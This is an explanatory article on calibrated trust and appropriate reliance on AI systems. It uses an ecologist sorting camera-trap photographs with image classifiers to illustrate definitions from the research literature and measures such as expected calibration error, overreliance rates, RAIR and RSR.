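# Calibrated trust in AI systems: what it means, how it is measured, and whether ease of use leads to overtrust

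## What does it mean to trust and rely on an AI system?

A person's trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The idea predates modern AI and comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories, where people sometimes left a faulty machine running and sometimes refused to use a sound one. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, gives examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and gave up the benefits of using them. Researchers now study the same failures in people who work with AI systems that label images, recommend decisions or write text.

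### An example: animals in camera-trap photographs

Suppose an ecologist has set up camera traps across a forest, which take a picture when they detect movement or warmth. Swaying branches can trigger them as well as deer, so after a few months she has tens of thousands of photographs, most showing only vegetation. She needs to know which ones contain an animal, but looking at them all would take weeks.

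She therefore downloads a pretrained vision model, an image model that other people have already trained and released. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, on a large collection of labelled pictures until its answers agree with the labels. One pretrained model is SpeciesNet, which Google trained on more than 65 million camera-trap images. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026), a tutorial for Australia's national biodiversity database, shows how to load it and run it on a folder of photographs in a few lines of Python. SpeciesNet uses a detector to find animals and draw a box around each, then a classifier to pick a label from a list of more than 2,000, one of which is "blank". Our ecologist's needs are simpler, so we will assume her model gives one of two answers, "animal" or "empty".

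The model gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. As a rough guide, Sharma and Zhao suggest that a label scoring above 0.9 is likely to be reliable, one between 0.6 and 0.9 should be checked, and one below 0.6 should be treated with caution. Their own run shows why the middle range needs checking. They gave the model 13 photographs from records of feral pigs and cats. For one of them, the classifier's best guess was "blank", with a score of 0.72, and the software's final output was "no cv result".

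Users turn scores into decisions by choosing a threshold. Microsoft's *Camera-Trap AI, What It Is and Why It Matters* describes a workflow in which the user keeps every photograph where the model detects something above the threshold and treats the rest as blank. On a mostly empty collection, this can cut the number of pictures left for human review roughly tenfold, but some of the discarded pictures may not be blank. The Ontario Ministry of Natural Resources measured this loss on 193,226 images with MegaDetector, a widely used free model that finds animals, people and vehicles without naming species. At the most cautious setting, the ministry could discard 38% of the images (about 73,000) and lose 1.4% (about 175) of the 12,530 that had something in them.

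### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the ecologist's attitude towards the model, her willingness to depend on it when she cannot be sure of the outcome. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. If she meant to look at every photograph anyway, a wrong answer would do her little harm and she would hardly need to trust the model. An earlier definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, written for people in organisations, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See regard that willingness as an intention that follows from trust. They borrow a framework from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The ecologist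 hears that the model did well in a neighbouring reserve (a belief), comes to feel that she can depend on it (trust), plans to delete whatever it marks as empty (an intention), and then deletes the files or does not (behaviour). Deleting the files is not itself trust under either definition.

The deletion is an example of reliance, which means acting on the system's output, regardless of how the person feels about it. Observers can see reliance, but they have to ask about trust or infer it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a person whose decision agrees with the system's may have reached it independently. For example, an ecologist who looks at a photograph, sees nothing and files it as empty has not necessarily relied on a model that also labelled it empty.

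A model's trustworthiness is how well it does the task under the conditions in which the ecologist uses it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, stresses that trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it. Some people will not trust even an excellent model, and people often trust a poor one.

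Any of these can change without the others changing. Suppose the ecologist has a report due in the morning and 40,000 photographs still to sort. She thinks the model is bad at night pictures, but she accepts all its answers because she has no time to check them. She relies on it completely despite trusting it little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the motives that, along with trust, shape reliance. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found the same combination of low trust and high reliance in interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students doubted the accuracy of AI explanations but used them heavily, because the AI was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One who called it "terrible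 at math" also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight students' accounts of their own habits with AI study help show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to several earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. An ecologist with only thirty photographs would probably look through them herself, even if she trusted the model.

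Trustworthiness can also change without anyone noticing. If the ecologist moves her cameras from woodland to open heath, the model's error rate may rise while her attitude and routine stay the same. A software update can have a similar effect. The MegaDetector user guide warns that version 5 produces a very different range of confidence values from version 4, and tells users not to carry over their old thresholds. Someone who missed the warning would keep relying on the model as before, with a threshold that no longer sorted the pictures the same way. Trust can also change while trustworthiness stays the same. If a colleague shows the ecologist one absurd mistake, such as a tree stump labelled as a badger, her trust may drop even though the model is no worse than before.

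### Too much and too little

Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) write in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that overtrust exposes people to harm they could have prevented, while undertrust deprives them of a system that works. Overtrust and undertrust are attitudes. The corresponding behaviours are overreliance, or acting on output that is wrong, and underreliance, or rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case.

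The literature does not consistently separate the attitude from the act. Visser and colleagues, for example, use "overtrust" to mean relying on a system when one should not. The distinction matters because overtrust tends to produce overreliance, but neither guarantees the other. The ecologist with the deadline overrelies without overtrusting. Another ecologist might believe the model is infallible, yet never act on an error because that week's pictures were easy.

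In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley made a largely similar distinction between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they name false alarms as a common cause. They argue that designers often set the balance between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is.

When animals are rare, most of the camera-trap photographs that a classifier flags can be empty. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) tested a classifier adapted to British wildlife, paired with a version of MegaDetector, on pictures from a citizen-science archive. It gave an animal label to 99.4% of the photographs that contained an animal and to 29.7% of the empty ones. (In a sample of 48 of those "empty" photographs, at least five did contain an animal that the human labels had missed.)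 At those rates, in a collection of 10,000 photographs of which about 6.5% contain an animal, as in Ontario, the model would flag nearly all of the 650 with animals and about 2,800 empty ones. An ecologist would open about four empty pictures for every one with an animal. She may well drop the model as useless, although it has missed almost nothing and spared her about two thirds of the work.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The ecologist shows it when she sees a pale shape at the edge of a frame, reads the label "empty, 0.94", and discounts what she saw, deciding that the shape must be a rock. If she never opens the blank pile, she has no contrary evidence to weigh, and Parasuraman and Riley would call that a failure of monitoring. Both can lead to overreliance, and Ibrahim and colleagues list automation bias as one of several explanations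 for it, alongside complacency and the wish to hand mental work to the machine.

### A calibrated model is not calibrated trust

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "calibrated" in a second sense, which can cause confusion. They call a model calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. If a model labels 100 photographs "animal" with a score of 0.7, and 70 of them contain an animal, the model is calibrated at that score. A user who ignores the scores may still accept all 100 labels and wrongly record an animal in 30 of the photographs.

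A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. One sorts the model's answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. A value of zero means perfect calibration. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), which presents a classifier for African tropical forests, reports a value of 0.17, an average gap of 17 percentage points. The model was underconfident, because in most bins it was right more often than its scores implied, and the paper advises against reading the scores as calibrated probabilities. A person could still have well-calibrated trust in such a model if she had checked a few hundred of its answers and learned that it was right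 about 85% of the time on her pictures when its score was 0.7.

Sharma and Zhao explain that a score of 0.93 means the model assigns 93% of its probability mass to a label. This is a calculation inside the model, so someone has to check answers with that score against labelled photographs to find out whether 93% of them are right.

A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose a model labelled every photograph in the Ontario collection "empty", each time with a score of 0.935. Since about 93.5% of the pictures were empty, the model would be almost perfectly calibrated and about 93.5% accurate, but it would never detect an animal. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a set of test photographs for monitoring crop-damaging wildlife in Japan, therefore scores calibration and classification separately.

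### Published accuracy and accuracy on one's own photographs

Before she downloads a model, the ecologist will probably look up how accurate it is. The published figure is usually an average over a test set, a collection of labelled pictures that the developers kept out of training. The model's average accuracy on her photographs will match that figure only if they resemble the test pictures in the ways that affect its accuracy. A difference between the images a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on is called distribution shift.

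A model's accuracy can fall sharply in new locations. Fergus cites an earlier study by Schneider and colleagues in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the camera locations used in training to 68.7% at other locations. His own classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.991 on held-out test pictures and about 0.85 on the citizen-science photographs. (F1 combines the share of a species' pictures that the model identifies with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct; macro-F1 averages this across species, giving rare and common ones equal weight.) Part of that fall reflects a harder test, because the held-out pictures were already cropped to the animal and the others were whole photographs. A related model in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) had a smaller drop, from 0.991 on held-out crops to 0.902 on 27,678 photographs from other datasets.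 The two models' identical scores on held-out pictures therefore did not indicate which would do better elsewhere. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which reports strong results for a detector of British mammals, acknowledges that such figures routinely drop when people first use a model somewhere new.

A published figure may also measure something other than what the user needs. When Fergus scored the models on equally broad labels, SpeciesNet was right for 73.4% of the photographs and his own classifier for 88.8%. But SpeciesNet mistook only 7.4% of the empty frames for animals, compared with 29.7% for his classifier, and it still detected 98.2% of the animals. An ecologist who only wants to remove empty photographs could therefore have more reason to trust SpeciesNet, despite its lower overall accuracy. To find out how well either model works in her own forest, she would have to label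 a random sample of her photographs, including some that the model had marked as empty, and compare her labels with the model's.

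## When is a person's trust calibrated?

Calibrated trust matches a system's trustworthiness, but trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is usually measured as a percentage, so it is not obvious what counts as a match. Researchers have proposed different criteria since the 1980s. Some require only the right overall level of trust, while others require trust to vary with the situation or to have the right cause. Others judge behaviour, by whether a person follows the system's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones.

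### Matching trust to performance

In 1987, Muir wrote about calibrating people's trust in computerised decision aids. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, summarises the idea as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. On this view, trust should fall as well as rise with the machine's competence, so a designer who only tries to increase trust has the wrong aim. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) trace to Muir's paper the idea that an operator needs a mental model accurate enough to understand and predict what a system will do. An ecologist who knows that her classifier misses small animals at the edge of the frame can predict its mistakes better than one who knows only that it is right nine times out of ten.

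Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. They plot trust on the vertical axis and capability on the horizontal axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust), and falls short of it below the diagonal (undertrust, which they call distrust). They also use two properties, resolution and specificity, to describe how closely trust follows capability when capability varies.

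Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the ecologist has tried three models, which were right on 60%, 80% and 95% of her photographs, and she rates her trust in them at 78, 80 and 82 out of 100. Her trust is about right for the middle model, but she overtrusts the worst and undertrusts the best. Her resolution is poor, because a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to her trust.

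Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular situation. An ecologist's trust has high functional specificity if she trusts SpeciesNet to detect an animal but doubts the species name it gives. A colleague's trust has low functional specificity if, after seeing the model misname a badger, the colleague stops using it even to remove empty photographs. Trust has high temporal specificity if it changes with conditions, as when the ecologist trusts the model less during a week of fog and more once the fog lifts. If she considers only the model's long-run average performance, she will trust it too much in the fog and perhaps too little on clear days.

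People who are generally very trusting of machines may still have well-calibrated trust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, a possibility they leave to further research.

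Numerical trust ratings are still hard to compare with a system's performance, because a person who scores 80 on a trust questionnaire does not necessarily expect the system to be right 80% of the time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), as reported by Visser and colleagues, make the comparison easier by defining appropriate trust as the alignment between a system's perceived and actual performance. If the ecologist estimates that her model is right on 90% of her photographs, then labels a random sample and finds that the figure is nearer 82%, she has overestimated its accuracy by about eight percentage points.

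The disadvantage is that a belief about a system's performance differs from a willingness to depend on it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, mention an early experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

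### Warranted trust

All these definitions compare trust, or a belief, with performance, regardless of how the trust came about. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) add a requirement about its cause. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. One can tell which it is by imagining the system made better or worse at its task. If that change could alter the person's trust, the trust is warranted.

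They also hold that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The ecologist might trust a model to label most photographs correctly, or not to miss animals. A model that labels every photograph in the mostly empty Ontario collection "empty" would fulfil the first contract but not the second. The contract also includes the context, so she can trust a model in woodland without trusting it on heath.

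Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the system reaches its answers and the process fits her idea of sound reasoning. An ecologist might gain some intrinsic trust by learning that a classifier bases its answers on the animal in a photograph and ignores the date stamp. Trust is extrinsic when it comes from evidence of what the system does, such as its record in use, its score on a test set or an expert's opinion of it. Extrinsic trust also requires the evaluation to be trustworthy, so a high score on photographs from a woodland gives the ecologist little reason to trust the classifier on her heath.

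Trusting a model because a well-known company made it does not fit this scheme. Jacovi and Miller regard it as trust in people, extended to their product, and think the question of whether it is warranted is ill-defined.

### Single answers, and a confusion of terms

Even a user whose trust in a system is well calibrated cannot tell from that trust alone which of its answers are wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore study behaviour case by case. They ask a person to decide, show the system's advice, and let the person decide again. If the ecologist first marks a photograph "empty" and then changes her answer when the model correctly labels it "animal", she has relied on it appropriately. If she was right at first and switches to the model's wrong answer, she has overrelied. From such cases they calculate one rate for following correct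 advice and another for resisting incorrect advice.

However, Schemmer and colleagues say that people achieve "appropriate reliance" only when they perform better with the system's advice than either they or the system would alone. Suppose the ecologist, working alone, is right on 80% of her photographs and the model on 90%. In a set of 1,000, she corrects 40 of the model's 100 errors but overrides 50 of its correct answers, and ends up with 890 right. The model has helped her, and she has made many good decisions case by case, but she has not relied on it appropriately in this stricter sense because the model alone would have got 900 right.

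Mehrotra and colleagues found similar differences across the field, with no single agreed definition. Their search for work on appropriate trust and related ideas published between 2012 and mid-2022 returned 1,697 articles, of which they selected 65 for review. The most common related terms were "calibrated trust" (16 papers), "appropriate reliance" (8) and "warranted trust" (6), and authors often used such terms interchangeably. One paper defined warranted trust as a match between a system's actual and perceived capabilities. This is nearly McGuirl and Sarter's definition of appropriate trust, and it omits the cause that Jacovi and Miller consider essential. Another paper defined appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which people used a model's correct prediction or did not use an incorrect one, which is a measure of reliance.

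Two studies may both report that an intervention improved "appropriate trust" even though one asked people how they felt and the other counted their decisions. Nearly 40% of the papers in the review assessed trust as a belief, about 26% measured behaviour, and nearly 20% combined self-reports with behaviour.

Mehrotra and colleagues sort the terms into beliefs, intentions and actions. They define appropriate trust as a belief about a system's trustworthiness that matches its actual trustworthiness. In their example, Mary doubts her new GPS but decides to use it on an unfamiliar route because it seems better than nothing. If the GPS is accurate, her intention to use it is well placed, but her trust is too low to be appropriate.

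### Accepting every answer

Suppose the ecologist accepts every answer from a model that is right on 90% of her photographs. Whether she overtrusts it depends on how often she expects it to be wrong. If she expects about one wrong label in ten, and her study can tolerate that, her trust is calibrated by Muir's definition and by McGuirl and Sarter's. If she thinks the model hardly ever makes mistakes, she overtrusts it. Her behaviour looks the same either way. In 1,000 photographs, she will act on about 100 wrong labels, so she overrelies about 100 times.

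Whether she could do better depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern that a person could recognise, from systematic errors, which do. If all the errors are random, she will get the most labels right by always following the model if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never following it if it is less accurate. In an example they cite from Wang and colleagues, an automated system is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. The person then does best by always relying on the system, although this means sometimes following a wrong answer.

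Now suppose the errors are systematic. Of the 1,000 photographs, the cameras took 800 by day and 200 at night. The model is right on 98% of the day pictures and 58% of the night pictures, which gives 784 + 116 = 900 correct labels. If the ecologist can label 85% of the night pictures correctly herself, she should accept the model's answers by day and use her own at night. She would then have 784 + 170 = 954 correct labels. She could know the model's overall accuracy exactly and still accept all its answers, so the gain comes from greater specificity, which means knowing where the errors are.

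Jacovi and Miller give a more extreme example, a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. A user then learns from an explanation that the model's errors follow a pattern. A credit-scoring model, for example, might be right more often about some groups of applicants than others. The model's average accuracy has not changed, but the user can now tell when it is likely to be right. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on this ability.

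Accepting every answer can therefore be a sensible policy, so it does not show that someone's trust is miscalibrated. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that following every right answer and rejecting every wrong one is a theoretical ideal, because people cannot pick out random errors.

### Trust that comes from the interface or from ease of use

The causal definition matters most when a person's trust is at the right level for the wrong reason. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a high-quality graphical interface. Good interfaces tend to come with good models because a project with a large budget can afford both, but the interface does not make the model's predictions accurate.

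Suppose the ecologist assumes that her software is right about 90% of the time only because it looks professional, and by luck she is correct. Her trust is appropriate by McGuirl and Sarter's definition, because the performance she perceives equals the actual performance, and it also lies on Lee and See's diagonal. But it is unwarranted on the causal definition, because she would have trusted a worse model with the same interface just as much.

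Mehrotra and colleagues accept that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, and give the similar example of a shopper who trusts a website because of its polished design. Jacovi and Miller argue that trust is ethically desirable only if it is warranted, but concede that unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model will not lead to disappointment. The choice between these views makes a practical difference only when conditions change. If the ecologist moves her cameras and the model's accuracy drops to 70%, the interface will look as good as before and she will probably keep expecting 90%. Had she based her trust on regular checks of a labelled sample, the next check would have lowered it.

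The same reasoning applies to ease of use. How easily a model runs depends on its packaging, not on whether its labels are correct. An ecologist could replace a model's weights with much worse ones and still run it with the same few lines of Python. If she trusts a model because it ran on the first try, her trust is unwarranted, even if she happens to trust it the right amount.

Ease of use, like a good interface, may justify a slightly more favourable first guess about a model's quality, since a careful team may both train a good model and write good software. But even if the same skill or money produced both, the ecologist still doesn't know how the model will perform on her heath. And if one software library makes every model equally easy to run, she can't use ease of use to tell the good ones from the bad.

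Ease of use can also contribute indirectly to warranted trust. The short code might encourage the ecologist to try the model on 300 photographs that she has already labelled. If she trusts the model because it does well on them, its accuracy is the cause of her trust, and the convenience only made the check easier. Under the causal definition, convenience therefore makes trust unwarranted only when it replaces evidence.

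Jacovi and Miller propose a test that could separate these possibilities. An experimenter measures people's trust, makes the system better or worse, and measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The timing matters because people can respond only to evidence that reaches them. If the ecologist trusts a model because of a sound published test, swapping in worse weights after she has read the result will not affect her trust. Her trust was still warranted, because a worse model would have scored lower on the test. The experimenter would have to make the change before the test and then show her the new result.

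Jacovi and Miller say that methods for testing whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped. They cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. But the study is about display design, not how easily people can run a model.

### Harmless errors and unknowable answers

Next, suppose the ecologist uses a poor model, right on only 60% of photographs, to choose a new desktop background from her collection each morning. She would like an animal but does not mind getting ferns. With nothing at stake, she is not vulnerable, so she is not trusting the model as Lee and See define trust. Jacovi and Miller likewise hold that trust requires the user to perceive a risk. Visser and colleagues explain that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would call this confidence, since no risk is present.

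McGuirl and Sarter's definition still gives a result here. If the ecologist thinks the model is right 90% of the time, she overestimates its accuracy by 30 percentage points, even though the mistake is harmless. Counting how often she follows its wrong answers would also give a result, one that would look like serious overreliance. A researcher who gives people an easy task with nothing at stake can therefore collect numbers that look like measurements of trust without studying trust.

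Jacovi and Miller applied this criticism to ERASER, a collection of text datasets that researchers use to study explanations. They sorted seven datasets by how much effort the task takes a person and whether mistakes have undesirable consequences. Only two or three were suitable for studying trust. They estimated effort from the length of the text, so the sorting was rough, but it shows that few of the standard tasks give people a reason to depend on a model.

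The requirement of perceived risk also excludes some clear cases of what people ordinarily call overtrust. Suppose a beginner deletes every photograph that her model marks as empty because it has never occurred to her that the model could be wrong. She could lose a season's records, but she perceives no risk, so on Jacovi and Miller's definition she does not trust the model and cannot overtrust it. It seems better to say that her expectation of the model exceeds its trustworthiness and that she has a real stake in the outcome, whether or not she has noticed it.

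When a task has no knowable right answer, nobody can say how often the model is right, so nobody can compare its actual performance with what the user believes. Sometimes a right answer exists but nobody can find it, as when a blurred night picture shows either a fox or a small dog. In other cases there may be no right answer, as when a model scores landscapes by how wild they look. Calculating Schemmer and colleagues' rates requires a correct label for every item. Mehrotra and colleagues discuss a weaker test, whether a person's trust rises and falls as the system gets better and worse, but even this requires a way to tell that the system has improved.

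The idea of a contract partly solves this problem. The ecologist cannot check whether a landscape deserves a wildness score of 7, but she can check whether the model gives the same photograph the same score twice, or whether a date stamp in the corner changes the score. Her trust in the model's consistency could therefore be calibrated and even warranted, but that would not show that the scores measure wildness.

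### Does calibration suit every decision?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, turn this difficulty into a general objection. They argue that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it does not fit, though they do not reject it outright. They distinguish "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes, from "large-world" problems, where some of these are unknown or unknowable. A person in a small world may not know how likely an outcome is, but could in principle find out with more information. In a large world, the person may not even have a complete list of possible outcomes, or a settled goal.

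Their example is a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right that the path was shorter, and the hiker was right to believe it, but it is hard to call the decision a success. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

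Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration presupposes three things that such a decision may lack:

- A way to find out whether the system's output was correct, which they compare to an oracle. One can measure which path is shorter, but nobody can know in advance which path will prevent an injury.
- A stable standard for judging the system. People often form their preferences while they are deciding, and the system's advice may change them.
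- A fixed statement of the problem, with known goals and alternatives. If the only question is whether to accept "left", the hiker never considers whether to walk on at all.

They add that relying on advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, whose work they use, call this delegating and list it beside other strategies, such as following a rule or proceeding in small steps. The ecologist could follow a rule of checking every photograph from the valley where someone has reported a rare cat. She could also delete the pictures labelled empty from one camera and see what she has lost before deleting the rest. A study that records only whether she accepts each label would miss these decisions.

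The hiking example is not entirely fair to the definitions. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the hiker could trust the tool to find the shortest path but had no grounds for trusting it to find the safest. Stating the contract would have made the difference clear. The more persuasive part of the objection is that someone still has to decide that safety matters more than distance, and calibrated trust in the tool does not help with that decision.

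Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal treatment. Guo and colleagues, for example, use statistical decision theory to compare people's reliance with the best that a rational decision-maker could achieve. Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments don't specify the decision problem fully enough to support claims about how people should decide. On this view, researchers should state the probability and value of each possible outcome, then calculate how far people fall short.

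Benk and Sokol reply that this treatment works only after someone has defined the problem, because it assumes known outcomes and values, which large-world problems lack. They agree with Hullman and colleagues that many experiments do not fully specify the decision. But they object to the conclusion that studies outside the formal framework can only describe behaviour, because this would exclude the decisions that interest them most.

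Their answer refutes the claim that formal methods can make calibration workable everywhere, but it does not provide a replacement. They would judge a decision by whether the person framed it well and chose a suitable strategy, though they admit that such judgements are difficult and that people have a strong tendency to judge by results. Their paper is a conceptual argument and includes no experiment showing that judging the process leads to better decisions.

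The objection has little force for many uses of image classifiers. A person can usually tell whether a photograph contains an animal by looking at it. Human labels contain mistakes, and some pictures are too blurred to label, but a second reader or the next frame often helps. The ecologist can label a sample, measure the classifier's error rate on it and compare that rate with what she expected. A similar check works for a classifier that detects cracks in machine parts, if someone can inspect the parts.

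It has more force when the label is a matter of judgement. Suppose a model marks people in security footage as "suspicious" or rates photographs for beauty. Researchers can measure how closely its output matches the labels people gave its training pictures, but those labels may not have been right, and another group might have chosen different ones.

The objection also applies when someone uses checkable labels to make a decision that is harder to check. A biopsy can show whether a classifier was right to call a mole malignant without settling whether a frail patient should have had the biopsy. The ecologist can find out how often her model recognises deer and still not know whether the reserve should cull them. The model's list of labels may even affect how she sees the problem. If it identifies deer reliably but cannot identify the plants they eat, she may begin to judge the forest's health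 by the number of deer, which may be the wrong measure even if her trust in every deer label is perfectly calibrated.

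## How is the match between reliance and accuracy measured?

If researchers can check a classifier's labels, they can count how often people follow the right ones and how often they follow the wrong ones. It is harder to tell whether someone followed a label, since they may have reached the same answer independently. Most recent studies ask people for an answer before showing them the classifier's, to see whether the label changes their mind.

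### Answer, advice, answer again

Schemmer and colleagues use a two-step design in which people answer once before seeing the advice and once after. The design comes from research on advice between people, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, 20 of which used this design. Four showed people the advice together with the task, and some used both designs.

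*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used the two-step design with doctors recruited online. Each doctor read 30 patient descriptions. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis from four options, saw an AI's diagnosis and confidence score, and chose again. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its accuracy at about 71%.

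Suppose our ecologist marks each of 100 photographs "animal" or "empty" before she sees the model's label. Both she and the model are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. Only the model is right on 20, and only she is right on 10. In total, she is right on 70 photographs and the model is right on 80.

They disagree on 30 photographs. She switches to the model's label in 18 of the 20 cases where the model is right and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. She keeps her answer where they agree. She ends up with 60 + 18 + 2 = 80 correct labels, which is more than she would have got alone but no more than the model got.

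### Agreement and switching

The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the system's. The ecologist's is 96%, because she agreed with the model on 70 photographs from the start and switched to its answer on 26 more. She would have scored 70% even if she had ignored the model's labels, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate heavy reliance. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers have used such counts as evidence of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

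The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which the person changes their initial answer to match the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines it over all decisions, which gives the ecologist 26%. Srinivasan and Thomason count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, which gives her 26 out of 30, or 87%. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which definition each used.

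Neither fraction shows whether the changes were improvements. The ecologist would have finished with 84 correct labels if her 26 switches had included all 20 cases where the model was right, but with 76 if they had included all 10 cases where it was wrong. Her agreement and switch fractions would have been the same either way.

### Overreliance and underreliance rates

Researchers need the correct answers to measure how well reliance matches accuracy. The overreliance rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that a person rejects. The model is wrong on 20 of the 100 photographs, and the ecologist accepts its answer on 18 of them, so her overreliance rate is 90%. It is right on the other 80, and she rejects its answer on 2 of them, so her underreliance rate is 2.5%.

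Srinivasan and Thomason again count only initial disagreements. By their method, the ecologist's overreliance rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and her underreliance rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%. The overreliance rate is lower because it leaves out the 10 photographs that she and the model both got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue for leaving such cases out because leading someone into a mistake is ethically different from confirming one the person had already made.

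*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* sorts the possible outcomes under three views. Ten of the 22 studies use what it calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two follow Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The table applies all three views to the ecologist's photographs.

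| First answer | Model's label | Final answer | Photographs | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
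| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

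In the traditional column, every case with a correct final answer counts as appropriate reliance, so the total of 80 is the ecologist's accuracy. The labels also conflict. When she corrects a mistake by following the model, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, while Cabitza and colleagues call it beneficial overreliance.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues calculate their two rates, for following correct advice and for resisting incorrect advice, from the four kinds of case that they count. They call the rates relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

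RAIR = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

The ecologist's RAIR is 18/20 = 0.90 and her RSR is 2/10 = 0.20. She nearly always switches to the model's answer when it is right and her first answer was wrong, but she rarely keeps a correct answer when the model gives a wrong one.

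With only two possible answers, among disagreements, 1 − RAIR is the underreliance rate and 1 − RSR is the overreliance rate. With more answers, 1 − RSR can differ from the overreliance rate. For example, if a doctor switches from one wrong diagnosis to another that the AI suggests, Srinivasan and Thomason would count this as overreliance, but it would not affect RSR, which only includes cases where the doctor's first answer was correct.

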